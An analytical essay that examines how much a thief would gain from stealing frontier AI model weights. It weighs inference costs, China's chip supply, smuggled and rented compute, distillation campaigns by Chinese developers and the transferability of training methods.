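As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, that they knew of no such theft as of December 2025. Distillation does not count, because it does not copy the weights.

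In the closest criminal case, a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that Ding had founded a company in Shanghai and told investors it could replicate Google's technology. Ding also claimed to be one of ten people in the world who could do so. Prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding skip large parts of the design process.

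Ding stole knowledge about a complementary asset rather than about a model. The plans for a supercomputer could lower *F* for a company that wanted to build one, but the company would still need the chips, the building and the electricity. Ding's pitch to investors suggests he was trying to use the stolen knowledge to raise money for these assets, somewhat as CXMT's recipe may have justified its equipment order.

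The lack of a confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice. A developer that did notice might prefer not to tell its customers and investors, and a government that found out might keep quiet to protect its sources. In the industrial cases, investigators could find evidence such as a turbine in Massachusetts or photographs on a server. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would also leave evidence, because the developer could open an account and compare the model's answers with its own model's. Even then, the developer might have trouble telling a stolen model from a distilled one. Outsiders would have nothing to inspect if the thief used the model only on private machines.

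## Compute and chips: what it takes to run a stolen model

Even a thief who uses a stolen model only in private needs machines to run it. The thief avoids the cost of training, but the cost of inference grows with the number of questions and the length of the answers.

### What the theft saves

Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by spending more compute on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then introduced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it works for longer. This moves some of the cost from training a model to running it. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the change could make stolen weights less valuable.

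Ord supposes that pre-training stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while developers start using 100 times as much compute on each answer. Stealing the weights then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that falls by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improve. The thief still has to pay for the extra compute on each answer. If it served as many people as the leading companies do, running the model would be most of its total cost.

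A thief avoids the model's development cost, *T*, but still pays the cost of serving it to users, *D*. An imitator that developed the same model itself would pay *T* + *D*, so the theft saves *T*/(*T* + *D*) of the total cost. The thief saves 50% if serving costs as much as development, and 10% if it costs nine times as much.

Ord's rough figures are for a model with a trillion weights that was trained on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and gives answers 1,000 tokens long. After about 10 billion answers, serving the model has used more compute than pre-training did. OpenAI has around a billion users, so it would reach that point after ten answers per user. A thief with 1,000 customers who each ask ten questions a day would need more than 2,700 years, or 27 years if every answer were 100 times longer. The saving therefore depends as much on how many people the thief wants to serve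 as on the technology.

### Did development costs level off?

The percentage can be misleading. If *T* is $5 billion and *D* is $45 billion, the theft saves only 10%, but that is still $5 billion. The absolute value of stolen weights stops growing only if *T* stops growing, as Ord supposed.

The compute used for the final training run, which produces the model that customers use, stopped growing for a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025. But OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

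Both can be true because final training runs are a small part of R&D. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. A thief who takes the finished model pays for none of this.

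The table applies the formula to OpenAI. The serving cost for 2024 comes from Epoch AI, and those for 2025 and GPT-5 come from Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*

| | Development (*T*) | Serving (*D*) | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI's compute in 2025 | $9 billion | $8.8 billion | 51% |
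| GPT-5, including R&D staff | $5 billion | $4 billion | 56% |

The yearly figures are only a rough guide, since one year's research also contributes to later models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) supports the overall pattern. It reports that OpenAI used more compute for R&D than for inference in 2024 and split it roughly evenly in 2025. Serving costs grew faster than development costs, so the share of total costs that a theft would save fell, as Ord's argument implies, but the amount it would save rose by about $4 billion.

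GPT-5's finances also suggest that free research does not guarantee a profit. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. Inference cost $4 billion, and most of the rest went to staff, marketing and administration. Before R&D costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, with an estimated margin of −5% and a 90% range from −30% to 10%. A thief with the same sales and running costs would have done no better. It could save money by turning away free users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of the inference cost, but free service is OpenAI's main way of attracting paying customers.

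*T* is also too high if the thief had a cheaper lawful alternative. Denain and Wu point out that a company that is behind can learn which ideas work from the leaders and skip much of the experimentation. If such a company could build a comparable model for $1 billion and serve it for $4 billion, stealing the model would save it 20%, not 56%.

Ord also considers a future in which developers use heavy inference during training, then train a new model to reach similar answers without the long working. This would make stolen weights more valuable. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is a small example. It learned by repeatedly searching through possible moves and training its network to predict the results. The finished program was rated 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and 3,055 without it, about the level of a human professional. Someone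 who stole the network could play like a professional with very little computation, but would need the computation for search to do better. Ord expects developers to scale up inference both during training and in use.

### How many copies a thief can run

A thief's hardware also limits how many copies of the model it can run at once. With one eighth of the developer's hardware, a thief can run about one eighth as many copies if both use their chips equally well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could later run millions of copies of it. If a developer could run 2 million, the thief could run 250,000, or 125,000 if its chips or software were half as efficient.

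The developer and the thief could both run fewer copies if inference took more compute. If each copy needed 100 times as much, the developer could run 20,000 and the thief 2,500. The ratio would be the same, but 2,500 copies may be too few to support a business. In the earlier formula for the profit from theft, the thief's compute limits *q*, the number of units the thief can sell.

The thief has one advantage over someone training a model. Training works best with all the chips in one place, while inference can run across many data centres, though each site still has to hold the whole model.

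### Memory and the links between chips

Chips can calculate only with weights that are in the fast memory attached to them. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point for AI chips, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs 25 H100s for the weights alone, plus memory for users' conversations. Engineers can cut the number of chips by about half or more by storing each weight in one byte or less, usually with some loss of quality.

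Memory speed also matters, because the chips have to read the weights they use for each token. An H100 can read its full 80 gigabytes of memory about 41 times a second. By the same calculation, Huawei's Ascend 910C can read its full memory about 25 times a second. A company can answer many users with each reading, and many models use only some of their weights for each token, but a chip with slow memory may still spend much of its time waiting for data.

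A model spread over 25 chips also needs fast links, because the chips must exchange intermediate results for every token. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia's links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for a common standard that Huawei's chips have used. Huawei has since built a system that connects 384 chips through its own links, which are faster than that standard but less than half as fast as Nvidia's. The system has enough memory for 24 copies of the two-terabyte weights.

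A thief with thousands of assorted chips in separate offices might therefore have plenty of arithmetic on paper and nowhere to run the model.

### How much compute China has

Most research on who lacks AI chips concerns China, which has a large AI industry and faces American limits on the chips it can buy. China's total supply is uncertain because nobody publishes figures for smuggled or rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up the known and suspected sources. Zakaria converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak arithmetic speed with an H100's.

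| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, or about 9% without the rented chips.

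In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino started instead with the work that Chinese AI systems do. Corvino estimated that serving all users would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Deployed chips are idle part of the time, so serving would require about 431,000 of them, and training needs another 128,000. Corvino then assumed that only a fifth of China's chips were in use at any moment, which gives 2.8 million in all.

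The match with Zakaria's figure depends on the assumption that a fifth of the chips are in use, which no direct measurement supports. If a tenth were in use, Corvino's total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Together, the two articles make a figure of a few million plausible but do not narrow it much further.

H100-equivalents probably understate China's ability to run a stolen model. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Yet these chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total to about 4.1 million.

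Other published figures measure different things. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. It counted weak and strong chips alike and left out smuggled and rented ones. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a Chinese engineer's figure of 21% for China's share of the world's computing capacity, which is a broader category than AI chips.

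### Are Chinese companies short of chips?

Corvino estimated that serving users occupied only about 15% of China's chips, which seemed to leave ample room to run another model. Corvino thought the scarce resource was the best chips, which companies need for training. But token use worldwide has been growing about fivefold a year, and an increase of that size would require about 2.2 million deployed chips for inference alone, most of the estimated stock.

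By July 2026, there were signs that inference itself was running into limits. The most direct evidence is *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026), which reported that rapidly rising token use was causing shortages of advanced capacity, while some weaker chips were underused because of incompatible software and poor coordination.

Other evidence is more about future plans than current service. In November 2026 Tencent said that reduced access to compute could delay a later generation of its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data centre plans. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) also quotes an analyst who said that DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

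The shortage is partly Beijing's choice. Kok and colleagues report that the Chinese government had withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them to China. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told an American congressional commission that China apparently prefers to build up its own chip industry even if this causes near-term shortages.

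The analyst expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they had invested early in data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. A start-up with stolen weights would have to do the same. If several companies had a similar model, most of the gain from the theft would go to the owners of the chips, as in the bargaining game.

### The supply chain behind the chips

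Buying more chips is difficult because several bottlenecks limit production. The main limit on AI worldwide shifted from electricity to chips early in 2026, according to *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

**Lithography and manufacturing.** ASML makes almost all the advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns. Export controls keep the best of them out of China, much as they cut Jinhua off from its suppliers. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes advanced chips on older machines by printing one fine pattern in several coarser steps. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than half of these chips worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips. By November 2026 SMIC was running at 98% of capacity. CSIS relays claims that Huawei was testing a Chinese version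 of ASML's most advanced technology and hoped to manufacture with it in 2027. This constraint may therefore ease later, but it had not by late 2026.

TSMC is also short of capacity. Huxiu puts demand for TSMC's advanced production at about three times what the company can make, and a new factory takes two to four years or more to build.

AI chips use stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to hold the weights close to the processor. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much silicon to make as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix, a South Korean manufacturer, thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030. American controls also restrict sales of HBM to China. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT already makes DRAM, which gives China a starting point for making its own HBM, but stacking the memory is a further problem. HBM may be the tightest constraint on a thief,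 because inference depends so heavily on memory.

**Packaging.** The manufacturer or a specialist company then joins the processor and its HBM into one unit. American rules in November 2026 left packaging companies with fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign packagers.

**Software.** Engineers have used and improved CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, for more than 15 years. Huawei's alternative, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers have complained of crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers to help them move their programs. The weights are only numbers, so they can run on any suitable chip, but the thief may have to rewrite the code that runs them efficiently. This is especially likely if the developer used Google's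 or Amazon's chips, which are not on sale in China. The idle chips that Liang describes suggest that software was still a problem in mid-2026.

Chip design is the constraint that has loosened the most. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chips had about ten times the arithmetic speed of the best Chinese ones in 2018, but only three times in 2025. The memory speed of Chinese chips was improving by about 24% a year, compared with 13% elsewhere, and Huawei's 384-chip system has narrowed the gap in links between chips. These improvements make each chip more useful to a thief, but they do not let China produce many more chips.

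### Smuggled and rented chips

A thief that cannot buy chips legally may be able to get smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an April 2026 estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. It is well above Zakaria's estimate of 452,000, but the two ranges overlap.

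A single case can change these estimates substantially. Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggled chips are less useful than the same chips bought legally because Nvidia will not service them, and ChinaTalk says it is an open question how well other engineers can repair a large system.

Renting has been at least as important. A Chinese company can send its work to a data centre in Malaysia without any chip crossing the Chinese border. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, which fits another analyst's estimate, quoted by Kok and colleagues, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million, which is so wide because cloud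 companies do not disclose their customers.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has since announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips.

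The rule had effects within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected China's rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. It is too soon to know how much of this growth the rule will prevent.

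Compute counts as "significant" at a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked ones, so small users can stay below it. That many chips could hold 30 copies of a trillion-weight model, at 25 chips per copy, and each copy can serve many users at once. A thief would still take a risk by putting stolen weights on another company's machines, particularly if the company depends on American suppliers and wants to keep their goodwill.

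### Putting the chips in one place

National chip totals may be the wrong comparison. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips for one laboratory to match an American one, not as many as the United States has. On this view, China could already assemble the 100,000 chips that the largest American training runs were using, and might keep up as those runs grew to several hundred thousand.

The argument also fits the numbers for inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half of them for inference. By Zakaria's count, about half of the chips inside China could have matched OpenAI's entire inference capacity. American compute is also spread out. The five leading American developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's total.

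CSIS expects concentration to fail in the long run because training a single leading model may require millions of chips by 2030. That objection is weaker for a thief, who does not have to train the stolen model. But the cost of serving models keeps rising too. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. A stock of chips that matched OpenAI's in 2025 will fall behind unless it grows as fast.

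Giving half of China's chips to one laboratory would also be expensive, because Tencent, Alibaba and many others would lose those chips and the income they earn from them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls are less able to stop a single training run than to hold back a whole industry. A stolen model might run very well at one favoured laboratory while the country's other AI companies went short of chips.

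### Cheaper running and small-scale use

Running costs fall over time. Sevilla and colleagues think that better methods could make running models many times cheaper each year. If *D* fell from nine times *T* to three times, the share saved would rise from 10% to 25%. But progress also cuts the cost of developing an equally good model, by a factor of about four a year in the estimate Ord uses. If both costs fall fourfold, the share stays the same and the amount saved falls by three quarters. The thief may also miss some of the reduction in running costs, because developers can keep their best methods for efficient inference secret.

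The strongest case against treating compute as a barrier is that some valuable work needs few copies of the model. A company might want a model only to help its own engineers or to search for a new material. With reasoning models, it can also use 1,000 times the normal compute on one hard problem and very little on everything else. If the model cost $5 billion to develop and the company needs $50 million of inference, the formula gives a saving of 99%.

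That figure exaggerates the gain, because a company with such modest needs would have paid the developer for access rather than spend $5 billion developing a model. If the developer's margin is about a third, as OpenAI's was on inference in 2025, access for the same work would cost about $75 million, so the thief saves $25 million at most. That saving has to cover the engineers who run the model and the expected penalty. The gain is larger for a company that the developer refuses to serve, since its lawful alternative is a weaker model.

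## Data, engineers and keeping a copy up to date

A company that steals a model gets only one version of it. The developer still has the staff, data and computers to make a better version within months. Economists call an amount held at one moment a stock, and an amount that keeps arriving a flow. The theft adds to the company's stock of models but doesn't give it the developer's flow of new ones.

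A thief that wants to keep up needs its own training data and experienced researchers. The thief will need them sooner if other models overtake the stolen one quickly.

### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

Someone who stole Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would have had an exceptional model for about two months. It was one of the best models available that February, when Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that no other model quite matched the way it handled long tasks with software tools. By late April Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, reported that two Chinese models had beaten Opus 4.6 in a private test of hacking ability. By September Anthropic was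 selling a still newer model, Fable 5.

The open-weight models that a thief would compete with are only a few months behind the best models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of 4.4 months for open-weight models and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap is closing. They suggest that a stolen copy of the best model would stay ahead of open-weight models for three or four months after the original's release.

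Mozilla's estimate uses the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

Winter's formula for the value of lead time applies to thieves as well as innovators. Suppose that being ahead of the free models is worth $5 million a month to a thief, and that the free models catch up four months after the original's release. A thief who steals the weights on release day and spends six weeks getting them to run well has two and a half months left, worth $12.5 million. If the thief steals them two months after release, only two weeks remain, worth $2.5 million. Stealing a model before its release would give the thief more time.

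A stolen model does not get worse with age, so a company that needs it for one fixed job could use it for years. But a free model may soon do the same job.

### Distillation as a supply of training data

Distillation is one way to keep a copy up to date without another theft, because the copier can always query the newest model on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when the company released a new model, MiniMax, which was collecting answers from an older one, switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

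A distiller collects a stronger model's answers as training data. It discards the bad ones and uses the rest to train a base model, which has finished pre-training and can predict text but is not yet good at difficult tasks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the distiller can also use the stronger model to clean errors out of existing data and to grade its own model's attempts at hard problems.

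The copier needs a good base model of its own. The table gives scores from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) for DeepSeek's R1 and for three of Alibaba's Qwen models after training on R1's answers. AIME is a school mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
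| Largest Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Smaller student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The same teacher produced a strong student from the largest base model and a weak one from the smallest.

The copier also needs compute. The best models now go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Lambert explains in Interconnects that generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and that the model has to make them itself. The copier therefore cannot use another model's answers in their place.

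Finally, a developer who uses distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, has to work out which answers to use. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that distillation can speed up or replace only some stages of training.

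A thief who holds a model's weights can also use the model as a teacher to help train its next one. In some ways the thief has a better teacher than an ordinary distiller does, because it can see the private reasoning and token probabilities that are hidden from ordinary users. But the stolen copy never improves, and the thief has to generate all the answers on its own chips, while an ordinary distiller uses the innovator's.

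### How much data the distillers took

In its February 2026 complaint, Anthropic gave the number of exchanges that each of three Chinese developers had with its models. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives the totals in the last column.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
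| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |

Even MiniMax's total is small compared with the trillions of words used in pre-training, but it is large for the later stages of training. The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. MiniMax and Moonshot could have improved their models meaningfully with this data, but Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible.

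CNAS makes the totals sound larger than they are. It says that an equal third of the tokens would exceed the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 "by orders of magnitude". By Lambert's estimate, a third is about 8 to 21 times as much, and DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than the R1 dataset. The true totals may be much higher, though, because Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own models.

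### Why some developers need the data

The technology newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Interconnects) argues that the three developers Anthropic named distil because they lack data. All three are independent companies, whereas developers inside large Chinese technology groups can use data from the rest of the business, such as ByteDance's videos. American developers can buy expert-written training material from specialist firms such as Scale and Surge. China has no comparable industry, and one Chinese team that tried local suppliers found the quality too poor to be worth the money.

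In Teece's terms, such data is close to a generic asset in the United States, where developers can buy it, but it is scarce in China. Distillation lets a Chinese developer get some of it from abroad. If Interconnected is right, the shortage will not last, because selling training data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter. Cutting off distillation would then set the independent developers back only until Chinese suppliers improved.

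Later evidence partly contradicts the claim that distillation is mainly for independents. American agencies have accused Alibaba of distilling on an industrial scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, also found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to make training material in languages other than Chinese. A large company may still depend on distillation less than a small one, but having other data evidently does not stop it from distilling.

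Thieves can also take training data directly. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that hackers had just taken four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies data to leading American developers. Much of it was probably usable for training.

### The American advisory and its dates

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, not a supplement.

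The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak reasoning because scale shows how much effort the companies put in, not how much their models improved as a result. A better argument is that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on obtaining data, which makes independent progress look cheaper than it was.

The part on DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The DeepSeek dates below come from a timeline in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*.

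| Model | Released |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3** | December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these American models existed when DeepSeek released R1. Nor did two preview versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, which came out in spring 2025. So at least eight of the 12 listed models could not have helped to train the original V3 or R1.

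DeepSeek released updated versions of both models later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so the list does not fit the agencies' own period either, and it is a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one. The mismatched dates do not clear DeepSeek, because GPT-4o was on sale well before V3, and Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts that distilled its models to particular DeepSeek researchers.

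The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. American officials had made similar accusations that month. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the accusations lacked evidence and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

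The Reuters investigation found the same disagreement among people with inside knowledge. An American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has a motive for its claim, since the official was defending American policy and the other two may want to protect the reputation of Chinese engineers.

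Klein of Anthropic, the company that complained first, told Fox News that the copiers' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese developers' later stages of training, and Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they keep up.

Testing directly how much distillation helps would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because programming skill is easier to distil or because Chinese developers care more about programming.

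CNAS argues that distillation must be worthwhile, since capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not otherwise spend so much on it. This is a good reason to think that distillation is worth more than it costs, but not that it is worth more than the companies' own research. A cheap input can be worth buying even if it contributes little to the final result.

Lebovic's hacking test suggests that the copiers add a good deal themselves. Its ten scenarios used flaws that Lebovic's team had found but not published, so no developer could have trained its model on the answers. GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, both allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, regularly did better than it, which would be unlikely if they had only imitated it. However, ten scenarios in one field cannot show that the Chinese models were better overall, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1.

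Distillation probably helps a capable developer that is short of data, but nobody has shown it to be the main cause of China's progress. The innovator can also interrupt the supply of data. The American agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, which would make the data less useful, and the copier might not notice.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

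A thief might steal training methods instead of a model or its answers. Methods seem more valuable than a stolen model because the thief can reuse them for every later model. How much they help may depend on how much compute the thief has.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations. At that scale, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10 in total. When they added estimates from other research for the changes they did not test, the total was still less than 100.

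Most of the missing progress seems to come from methods that help more as the amount of compute grows. The main one is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, and this gave a total improvement of about 3,360 times:

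- The change from LSTMs to early transformers gives a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data gives a factor of 3.7.
- All the other changes together give a factor of about 2.6.

The factors multiply, so Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure the first two account for 88% of the progress.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and a thief who steals its new method has 1. Suppose also that the method makes compute go 50 times as far in a run of the developer's size but only 5 times as far in one of the thief's. When both use the method, the developer has the equivalent of 5,000 units and the thief has the equivalent of 5. The thief is better off than before, but the developer's advantage has grown from 100 times to 1,000 times. A rival with 100 units would get the full 50-fold gain from the same theft.

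A thief with little compute may also be unable to tell which stolen methods are worth using, because the best ones can look unimpressive in a small test. Small tests have misled developers too. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a recipe for balancing model size and data, based partly on experiments with small models. The recipe used too little data for large models, and other researchers corrected it in 2022. The rules in a developer's stolen notes might likewise hold only for the model sizes the developer had tried.

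The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the small-scale results, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, very small by 2023 standards, and a modest error in the trend would change the extrapolation considerably. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Some methods help everyone equally. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's weights for each token, roughly halves the compute needed at any size, by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use.

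Some methods may also be hard to transfer between companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a developer's improvements may suit only its own combination of models, hardware and supporting software. Such a method is cospecialised with the developer's other assets, and a thief with different chips might gain little from it. If most progress were this hard to transfer, smaller companies would catch up much more slowly, but they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress reached the whole field.

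### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether developers like MiniMax and Z.ai could make up the difference by using compute more efficiently. A method that helps all developers equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so only methods that help developers with less compute more can close the gap.

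Epoch AI expects richer companies to invent better methods at least as fast as companies short of compute, because they have more compute for testing ideas and can pay more for researchers. A shortage of compute may still encourage efficiency and bold ideas, as it seems to have done at DeepSeek.

Copying the leaders' methods helps more, and it can be quick. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's training compute, although the estimate for o1 is speculative. But even a company that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would make further progress in that time. The leaders can also learn from the smaller company, particularly when it publishes its weights.

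Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks the gap by a factor of several, but less than ten. For example, if distillation made a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold. The evidence is thin. It includes Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the reason.

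Epoch AI concludes that these companies probably cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It thought the gap in capability might widen as American companies built larger data centres. By December the gap had not clearly widened, since Raschka's figure of 93 days is no longer than the usual lag of about four months. So a follower with a tenth of the compute can apparently stay a few months behind, but a thief that wants to lead would need more compute of its own.

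### What engineers know

Toner says an important insight about training AI may take only a sentence or two, which a thief could find in an internal message. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company developed its technology.

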